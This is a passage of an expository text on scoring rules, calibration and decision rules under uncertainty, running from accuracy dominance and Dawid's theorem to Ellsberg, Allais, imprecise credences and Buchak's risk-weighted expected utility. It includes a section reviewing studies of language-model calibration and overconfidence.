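Her report affects only (r − p)², which is smallest when r = p, so she expects the best score from reporting her actual credence. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the actual credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

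The plain gap between forecast and result isn't a proper measure, though it looks more natural. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a gap of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and only 0.3 if she reports 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. Somebody draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has gaps of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3. An agent with a credence of 0 in every colour has a total gap of only 1, whichever ball is drawn. The Brier score correctly ranks the first agent as more accurate, with a total of 2/3 against 1 for the second.

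### Accuracy dominance

The Brier score provides an argument for coherence that doesn't involve a bookie. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Compare her with someone whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4, adding up each person's two scores:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

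Her incoherent credences score 0.02 worse than the coherent pair in either state, so she can know before looking at the sky that the coherent pair is closer to the truth. The coherent pair therefore *accuracy-dominates* hers.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, used this observation to give a general defence of the laws of probability, because he thought the Dutch book argument was too practical to show that incoherent beliefs are defective as beliefs. He argued that, on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every state, and no coherent set has such a rival. Nobody who cares about the truth should keep credences that are certain to be further from it than an available alternative. Joyce credits Roger Rosenkrantz with a similar argument from 1981 that used the Brier score. Christensen's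 example of the Bayesian Thought Police does not undermine the accuracy argument, because incoherent credences are less accurate than their rivals whether or not anyone punishes them.

The main objection is that the result depends on the scoring rule. If inaccuracy is the absolute difference between credence and truth value, credences of 0 in every colour dominate the coherent credences of 1/3, and the argument favours incoherence. Joyce therefore needs the reasonable measures to be strictly proper, and Levinstein finds it hard to see why caring about the truth should rule out improper ones. One answer is that coherent credences would undermine themselves under an improper rule, since an agent would have to think "I am 70% sure of rain, but being 100% sure would be more accurate". Joyce later derived propriety from the weaker principle that a reasonable measure never lets another set of credences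 dominate a coherent one. But the argument is meant to defend coherent credences, so a critic can fairly ask for an independent reason to protect them from dominance.

Even strictly proper rules disagree about which alternatives are better. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. On the Brier score, a coherent rival dominates hers if its credence in rain is between about 0.588 and 0.608. The *log score* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and on this score the range is about 0.592 to 0.613. A credence of 0.6 in rain is better on both, but the philosopher Aaron Bronfman pointed out that there may be no rival that is better on every legitimate rule. If so, an agent who hasn't chosen a rule can't name an alternative that is sure to improve on her credences. Some philosophers respond by declaring one rule correct,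 usually the Brier score. Levinstein doubts that Bronfman's objection succeeds, but he offers a different way to choose a rule, based on the decisions an agent expects to face.

### Calibration and information

Accuracy dominance doesn't help choose among coherent credences. An observer has to compare those with what happens. A single result is weak evidence, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but a long record is much stronger evidence. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability p that she uses, a proportion p of the events to which she gives that probability happen.

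The usual summary of how far a record falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An analyst sorts N forecasts into bins, typically ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the proportion of events that happened:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |average forecast in bin b − proportion that happened in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 60 days, of which 15 are wet, and 80% on 40 days, of which 26 are wet. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The measure is crude because errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel, and with few forecasts per bin even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show an error by chance.

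Perfect calibration also doesn't require any skill. As Dawid (1982) observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is calibrated. Her ECE is 0, but her forecasts give nobody a reason to take an umbrella on one day rather than another. Another calibrated forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. For someone who loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day or going without one on a wet day, acting on the constant forecast leads to an average loss of 0.3 a day, and acting on the varied forecasts leads to a loss of 0.1.

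The two forecasters have different Brier scores. In a group of cases with the same forecast p, where a proportion f of the events happen, the average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). This is the equation used to show that the rule is proper, with the frequency in place of the credence. Averaged over all groups, the first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures what Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, call refinement, which is how well the forecaster has separated the cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't. Both forecasters score 0 on the calibration term, but the constant one scores 0.21 on refinement and the varied one 0.09.

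### What calibration guarantees

Calibration matters for action because it makes the expected utilities computed from forecasts correct on average, for any policy that chooses its act a(p) from the forecast p alone.

1. Among cases with forecast p, the event happens in a proportion p, so the average utility is p · u(a(p), event) + (1 − p) · u(a(p), no event).
2. This is exactly the expected utility that the forecast gives to a(p), so the two also agree when averaged over all the forecasts.

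Choosing the act with the highest expected utility therefore does at least as well, on average, as any other policy that uses only the forecasts. This guarantee does not extend to groups selected using other information, or to any single case. For example, a doctor may receive calibrated forecasts of infection but treat only patients who look feverish. Among feverish patients with a 10% forecast, perhaps 40% are infected.

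Miscalibration can be harmful or harmless, depending on the stakes. Suppose that a forecasting system gives a 5% probability of infection to a group of patients of whom 15% are infected. Treating an uninfected patient causes a loss of 1 and leaving an infected patient untreated causes a loss of 10, so a doctor should treat when the probability of infection is above 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor sees 5% and doesn't treat. She expects an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per patient, but the actual average is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Treating everyone in the group would have reduced it to 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the bad forecast adds a loss of 0.65 per patient. If both errors cause a loss of 1, the threshold is 50%, so she should leave these patients untreated whether the probability is 5% or 15%, and the miscalibration does no harm.

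### Scores as averages over decisions

An error in a forecast leads to a worse decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the stated probability and the true frequency. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparing forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two acts. Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to show that a proper score is an average of the losses from such choices.

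To see how, fix the two error costs so that they add up to 1. At a threshold of q, a false positive then costs q and a false negative costs 1 − q. An agent with credence x acts at every threshold below x. If the event happens, she loses 1 − q at each threshold above x, where she failed to act. If it doesn't, she loses q at each threshold below x, where she acted for nothing. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her average loss is

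- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2 if the event happens
- ∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2 if it doesn't

These are the two possible Brier scores, each divided by 2. In the infection example, forecasting 5% instead of 15% loses 0.15 − q per unit of total stakes at each threshold q between 0.05 and 0.15, and nothing at any other threshold. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.005, again half of the Brier score's calibration term for the same error, which is 0.01.

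Other expectations about thresholds lead to other rules. Giving threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1, produces the log score. Weights concentrated around 0.5 produce a third standard rule, the spherical score. Levinstein thinks the spherical score roughly suits his own credences about rain, because his choices about umbrellas and picnics depend on whether rain is more likely than not. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a fire at his house matters a great deal because it affects what he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't matter. No standard rule fits that pattern exactly.

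This gives a better reason for using proper rules than closeness to the truth alone. An agent who maximises expected utility will always expect to choose at least as well with her own credence as with any other, so any score built from her expected losses is proper. It is strictly proper if she considers every threshold possible. But Levinstein assumes from the outset that the agent is coherent, based on the Dutch book argument, so his account can't replace Joyce's defence of coherence. His account also makes accuracy relative to purpose. A person whose threshold is 1/11 gains nothing by using the forecaster who says 90% or 10% rather than the one who always says 30%, because she will act every day with either.

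### Forecasts of many outcomes

A skin specialist needs more than one probability, so a system that analyzes a photograph of a lesion may give probabilities for ten diagnoses. The natural extension of calibration requires that, among patients who get the same list of ten probabilities, the diagnoses occur in those proportions. This is very hard to check because, even if the system rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 possible lists that add up to 1, and most would never come up often enough to test.

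Engineers often settle for *confidence calibration*, which concerns only the most likely diagnosis. If the system is 70% confident in its top diagnosis, that diagnosis should be right 70% of the time. But a doctor deciding on a biopsy needs to know how much of the remaining 30% is melanoma, which confidence calibration doesn't cover.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed *decision calibration* in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), starting from the choices people will make with the forecasts. Their definition uses a set of loss functions, each representing a possible decision-maker, and the decision rules that would be best for them if the forecasts were true. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for this set if, whenever a loss function is paired with a rule for choosing among the same acts, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. Every decision-maker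 in the set then knows her average loss in advance, and none could reduce it by using another's rule.

Zhao and colleagues proved that confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who can only name a diagnosis or say "I don't know" for a fixed loss. Calibration of the whole list of probabilities is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible loss function. The practical case of people who choose among a limited number of acts falls between these two. The amount of data needed in this case grows polynomially with the number of acts and outcomes, instead of exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also gave a method for adjusting an existing system, which improved decisions based on its classification of skin lesions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally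 inefficient even with two acts.

### A forecaster's view of her own calibration

A coherent forecaster must be certain that she will prove to be calibrated, even though coherence and calibration seem to be separate virtues. Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, knowing everything that has happened so far. A test set can be any selection of days, provided that the decision to include a day depends only on information available the day before. Dawid proves that she must be certain that, if the test set grows without limit, the gap between her average forecast for those days and the proportion of them that are wet will shrink to zero. The test set could be all the days for which her forecast is about 30%, so she must be certain that about 30% of those days will be wet in the long run.

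Given what she knows each evening, a forecaster expects the next day's error (1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't, minus her forecast) to be zero on average. From her point of view, the errors are like winnings in a series of fair bets, and the average winnings in such a series tend to zero.

Dawid found this result disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature every day that she considers equally likely to be too high or too low, and over several years 80% of days turn out warmer. Anyone else would tell her to raise her forecasts. But she started out considering the days independent, so she must regard the record as an extraordinary coincidence with no bearing on tomorrow. If she corrects her forecasts, she departs from her original credences and is incoherent. Dawid wrote that his confidence in "the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken". He suggested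 that forecasters treat their own probabilities like diagnostic software, which they trust until it stops working and then replace.

The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the forecaster in the theorem is barely imaginable. Her credences must already settle how she would respond to anything that might happen, including the invention of new meteorological theories. If they do, she has already decided what to make of a long run of warm days and has no reason to change her mind when one arrives. Kadane is persuasive about what the theorem assumes, but his reply implies that people who sensibly learn from their mistakes aren't following the theory to the letter.

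Oakes (1985) proved that no credences correct themselves in every possible case, so the conflict cannot be removed that way. Whatever definite rule a forecaster follows, it could rain every time she puts the chance of rain below 50% and stay dry the rest of the time, which would leave her forecasts miscalibrated.

Yet a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomizing. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. Some randomized method brings the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as the forecaster likes, whatever the sequence, and it requires no knowledge of the events. A calibrated number therefore need not express a belief about the event, and good calibration isn't evidence that the forecaster understands anything. Foster and Hart conclude that experts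 should be identified by their Brier scores, since a method without knowledge can't guarantee refinement. They also show that a simple procedure can correct an expert's calibration as the forecasts come in without losing her expertise.

### The calibration of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text by minimising the log score. Because this scoring rule is strictly proper, the resulting *base model* should have fairly well-calibrated probabilities for tokens. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer.

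Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the finding to the meaning of longer answers. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as its confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because training removes miscalibration that is easy to fix. A model that was right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident could reduce its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. It can do this only if it can predict, before the first word, which answer it is likely to reach. A model that writes out a chain of reasoning first often can't, and calibration was unreliable under those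 conditions. Parts of this explanation are still conjecture, but it correctly predicted which models and response styles would be calibrated.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with published weights on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They also tested the tuned versions with and without the chat format that users normally see. The expected calibration errors for the three larger models, and the average for all six, were:

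| | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average of six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The tuned models' accuracy rose by a few percentage points even as their probabilities became less useful for decisions. Those figures come from token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked the tuned models, in the chat format, to state a percentage for each option in turn, the average error was about 0.61. Only one option in four is correct, so the models must have stated high confidence in many wrong options. Their confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the wording of the confidence question, when the answer was presented as their own rather than the user's. Who gave an answer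 is not evidence of whether it is right. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

The damage seems to come from what post-training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under that rule a guess is worth making at any credence above zero, so training for a high score encourages confident guessing. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that the damage is reversible. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on correct answers after its reinforcement learning lowered its average calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but it didn't fix the underlying problem.

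Forecasts of real events are a harder test, because the answers aren't in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to several models. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 69.3% of them, with a calibration error of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227. GPT-5.2-XHigh was right on 65.3%, but its calibration error was 0.395 and its Brier score was 0.433, much worse than saying 50% every time. If it had given each answer a probability of 65.3%, its Brier score would have been about 0.227, the same as Claude's, so nearly all of its disadvantage came from overconfidence. Claude was the only model to beat a constant forecast of 40%, the proportion of questions that resolved yes, and its margin was narrow.

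Newer models do better on a different test. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. Searching improved the Brier scores of all eight and the calibration of seven. The best models were about as accurate as market prices on the 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%, whether or not they searched. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading models made similar predictions about the tournament's matches but differed sharply in calibration.

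Wang and colleagues found the same kind of difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models' Brier scores were close, at about 0.173 and 0.181, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.06 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, so Astra's result is compatible with perfect calibration. Claude's error is probably too large to be due to chance. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a model's forecasts, although it doesn't ensure that the model's own choices follow them. Claude's average gap of 11 percentage points is about as large as the error in the infection example.

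## Decision rules other than expected utility

Well-calibrated credences make expected utilities correct on average, but this helps only an agent that chooses by expected utility. In two famous kinds of problem, many thoughtful people instead avoid bets whose chances they don't know, or give up expected utility to be certain of a good outcome. Philosophers and economists have proposed other rules under which such choices are reasonable. These rules use credences in different ways, so an observer who assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong credence from the agent's choices.

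### The Ellsberg urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person has to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow (60 with black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
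| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No credences fit both choices if a person maximises expected utility. Let r, b and y be her credences in red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II means that r > b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Changing the utility of money doesn't remove the conflict, because there are only two prizes. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow.

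Some people, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, made choices that fit the axioms. But many others violated the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking the axioms over. According to Ellsberg, they included Savage himself, "when last tested by me", though Ellsberg had been reluctant to try him again.

Older rules for choosing without probabilities don't explain the pattern either. *Maximin* picks the act with the best worst outcome, but the worst outcome of all four bets is winning nothing, so it ranks them equally. *Minimax regret* picks the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. In both pairs, either choice could leave a person $100 worse off than the other would have, so this rule also ranks the two choices equally. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) still lists these two rules and expected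 utility as the three most prominent. It finds a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated act, but no agreement on how to choose among undominated acts.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about *ambiguity*, which is high when their information about the chances is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. They know that a third of the balls are red, but the proportion of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. Their dislike of ambiguity has limits. Many would still rather bet on red with one red ball removed from the urn, but they eventually switch to black as the known chance gets worse.

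### Maxmin expected utility

An *imprecise credence* represents belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. For the urn, the natural set contains every function that gives red 1/3 and black some value from 0 to 2/3, with yellow taking the rest. The *maxmin expected utility* rule calculates an act's expected utility by each function in the set, and ranks acts by the lowest result. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the four bets come out as follows:

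| | Range of expected utilities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II (black) | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III (red or yellow) | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule therefore favours I over II and IV over III, as most people do.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved a representation theorem for this rule. They used Anscombe and Aumann's framework of horse races and roulette wheels but weakened its independence axiom. In their version, mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve the preference between them only if the third act gives the same prospect in every state. They also added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two acts is at least as good as either if the agent is indifferent between them.

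A second urn, with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, illustrates the new axiom. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, and neither might a bet on black. But if a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The coin acts as a hedge, and the original independence axiom gives no credit for hedging. Under the new axioms, and the usual requirements such as completeness and transitivity, the agent maximises her lowest expected utility over some set of probability functions. Unless she is indifferent to everything, only one closed and convex set fits her preferences. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

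The set is unique only given the maxmin rule, so the theorem does not establish what she believes, as Savage's theorem had seemed to do. Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule, which scores each act by adding ρ times its expected utility on the agent's best estimate to (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility, where ρ measures her confidence in the estimate. Suppose her best estimate gives each colour 1/3, and ρ is 1/4. Bets I to IV then score 1/3, 1/12, 5/12 and 2/3, so she again chooses I over II and IV over III.

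These scores, like those of every other act, are also the lowest expected utilities over a smaller set, in which black has a probability between 1/12 and 7/12. Someone who considers any mixture of black and yellow possible, but gives her best estimate some weight, therefore makes the same choices as someone who rules out the extreme mixtures and looks only at the worst case. The theorem assigns the smaller set to both of them, which misdescribes what the first person considers possible.

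A follower of Savage would object that both rules count bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person replying that he would trust his best estimate if the stakes were pennies, but that he knows how little it is based on. Ellsberg doesn't regard this person as a pessimist, because the person doesn't expect the worst. An observer who described his choices with ordinary probabilities would have to give black a probability of 1/12 when he considers bet II and 7/12 when he considers bet III. These probabilities can describe each choice separately, but they can't be the belief behind his choices.

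### E-admissibility

Isaac Levi's *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) proposes a less demanding rule for imprecise credences. An act is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one probability function in the agent's set, and a rational agent may choose only E-admissible acts. In the Ellsberg problem, bet I is better than II, and III is better than IV, if the probability of black is below 1/3. Both preferences reverse if it is above 1/3. The agent's set includes functions of both kinds, so both bets in each pair are E-admissible. The common choices, I and IV, are therefore permissible, but so are II and III, and E-admissibility alone doesn't explain why so few people choose those. Levi allows further conditions, which depend on the agent's values, to decide among E-admissible acts. An agent who then picks the act with the highest minimum expected utility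 will choose I and IV.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, uses another example to separate his rule from its rivals. An agent whose credence in H could be anything from 0 to 1 has three options:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | +55 | −45 |
| Second gamble | −45 | +55 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin recommends refusing, since the expected utility of either gamble could be as low as −45. E-admissibility forbids refusing, because the expected utilities of the two gambles always add up to 10, so each function gives at least one gamble an expected utility of 5 or more. A third rule, *maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley defended, allows any option unless a single other option is better by every function in the set. It permits all three options here.

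If the payoffs change to +45 and −55, refusing is the best option for an agent with a credence of 0.5, so it becomes E-admissible. Maximality compares options only in pairs and permits all three in both versions, which Levi thinks ignores a difference that matters. However, E-admissibility has an odd result in the first version, where the agent may refuse either gamble if it is offered alone but may not refuse both if they are offered together. Levi accepts this. Choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit the agent to thinking it best overall, since she hasn't settled on one probability function. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, likewise argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity looks for robust choices, which legitimately depend on the other options, and he treats ambiguity aversion as only a "semi-rational" response.

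Maxmin, E-admissibility and maximality all reduce to expected utility when the set of probability functions has only one member, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note. None of the three rules specifies what the set describes. Levi distinguishes an agent who has an exact credence but can't work out what it is from one who has no exact credence. The first agent should choose as though she had settled on some number, and should use the same number in every decision. E-admissibility is meant for the second agent.

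### Elga's two bets

Many defenders of imprecise credences think some evidence is too unspecific to justify an exact number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) illustrates this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact credences, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise ones to action.

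His argument concerns an agent who cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever her credence in H. If she has an exact credence p in H, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25p for bet A and 25p − 10 for bet B. She will accept A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. But suppose her credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. E-admissibility lets her refuse each bet as it is offered, and so forgo a certain $5.

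Elga considers and rejects several ways to rule out refusing both bets. The agent could bet as though her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. But she would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and if her evidence is too vague for an exact credence, it is surely too vague for an exact price. Or refusing A could remove from her set all the functions on which accepting A is better, which would leave a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and require her to accept B. But refusing a bet is no reason to change her credences in this way, just as putting on a rain poncho is no reason to become more confident of rain. Finally, she could be required to plan ahead and accept B if she has refused A. Elga objects that the consequences of accepting B are the same whether or not she was offered A, and she cares only about those consequences.

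Levi considered a similar case in 1985 and saw no obligation to use the same probability function in both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that his assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013) found an acceptable rule that gives the right answer for Elga's two bets, but he devised a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to resolve.

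The clearest reply is that a maxmin agent can plan ahead. If she looks at each bet on its own, she will refuse both, since their lowest expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. But she can instead work backwards from the second decision. If she has accepted A, she will accept B too, because both bets together give her a certain $5, while the lowest expected value of A alone is −$5. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B and get nothing. So her first choice is between $5 and $0, and she accepts A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maxmin escapes his argument for this reason, and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point.

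He adds that the maxmin rule has another awkward result, which is that an agent must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of *dilation*, where an agent's credence becomes less precise whatever she learns. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and also draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. The agent's credence in heads is exactly 0.5, and her credence in red is anything from 0 to 1. A friend who has seen both results offers to tell her only whether they match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. By every function in her set:

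- the probability of a match is 0.5;
- the probability of heads given a match equals the original probability of red;
- the probability of heads given no match equals 1 minus the original probability of red.

Either answer therefore spreads her credence in heads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose she can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. Before her friend speaks, the deal is worth $10 to her. Afterwards, its lowest expected value is −$40, and she will turn it down. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to $10 to keep her friend quiet. I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser with exact credences never has a reason to pay to avoid free information.

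Recent work tries to accommodate this problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the same information a separate value for each decision rule. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) uses an enlarged set of probability functions to evaluate plans that depend on future data, so that what looks best in advance agrees with what the agent will choose after seeing the data. Under certain conditions, this doesn't change her ranking of acts that ignore the data. But she plans with a larger set than the one she started with, and she enlarges it to make her choices consistent, not because her evidence has changed.

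### Risk-weighted expected utility

People also depart from expected utility when they know all the chances. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In one version, a numbered ticket determines the prize:

| | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
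| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather have a certain million than take even a 1% risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3, where the chance of winning is low either way and the larger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference means that 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) and the second means the opposite, so no utilities fit both. Allowing imprecise credences doesn't help, because the agent knows the chances and her set of credence functions therefore has only one member.

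A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* describes three possible responses: calling the preferences irrational, redescribing the outcomes, or rejecting expected utility theory. Someone who redescribes the outcomes might count "$0 after turning down a certain million" as worse than an ordinary $0. This can be reasonable, but redescription can also protect the theory from any evidence, as the appeal to the shoppers' supposed pleasure in large discounts could. Buchak rejects expected utility theory. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes her theory as adding a third parameter, the *risk function* r, to the agent's probabilities and utilities.

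To evaluate a gamble, list its outcomes from worst to best as o₁ to oₙ. The *risk-weighted expected utility* is

REU = u(o₁) + Σᵢ r(pᵢ) · (u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n

where pᵢ is the agent's credence that she will get oᵢ or something better. In other words, she is sure of at least the worst outcome, and she weights each possible improvement by r of her credence in getting it. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, a function such as the square root of p describes someone who seeks risk. With r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, because improvements that she isn't sure of getting count for less than their probability.

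Thoma and Weisberg report that Buchak's model of the Allais choices gives $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the four lotteries are worth:

- L1: 1
- L2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- L3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L4: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do. The expected utilities of L1, L2, L3 and L4 are 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, so an expected utility maximiser would choose L2 over L1 and L4 over L3.

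This rule undermines the betting account of credence. Take an agent whose utility is equal to money and who has a credence of 0.5 in A. A ticket that pays 100 if A is true is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, so the betting account puts her credence in A at 0.25. She will also pay only 25 for a ticket on not-A, so her credences would seem to add up to 0.5, although her actual credences are coherent. She would want 75 to sell the ticket on A, because she would have to pay out 100 if A is true, so there is no single price at which she would either buy or sell it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) calculates that a similar agent would value an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200 at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, although its expected utility is 50.

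### Risk aversion over time

An agent who follows Buchak's rule can have trouble with Elga's bets even if her credences are exact. If her credence in H is 0.5 and r(p) = p², she values each bet on its own at −10 + 0.25 × 25 = −3.75, so she refuses both. Elga's claim that exact credences easily accommodate the right answer is true only if the agent also maximises expected utility. As with the maxmin agent, it helps her to foresee that she will want B after accepting A.

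The more serious objection is that her preferences can change as events unfold. Suppose she draws one of 100 tickets. With 89 of them, she wins $1 million immediately. With the other 11, she can take $1 million or gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to L1 and planning to gamble amounts to L2, so she prefers the first plan. But if she draws one of the 11 tickets, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 and the million is still worth 1, so she will gamble. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay a little to remove the later choice. An expected utility maximiser never has this conflict, because the 89 tickets add the same expected utility to both plans.

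Buchak argues that a reasonable agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome and the chance of doing at least moderately well. Those features depend on what else might happen. The gamble carries a 10% chance of $5 million before the draw and about a 91% chance afterwards, so the agent can view it differently at the two times without contradicting herself. The same idea explains why the agent needn't value two bets separately when she knows she will be offered both. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defends her theory's treatment of the Allais preferences and Dutch books against Thoma and Weisberg and against Joyce.

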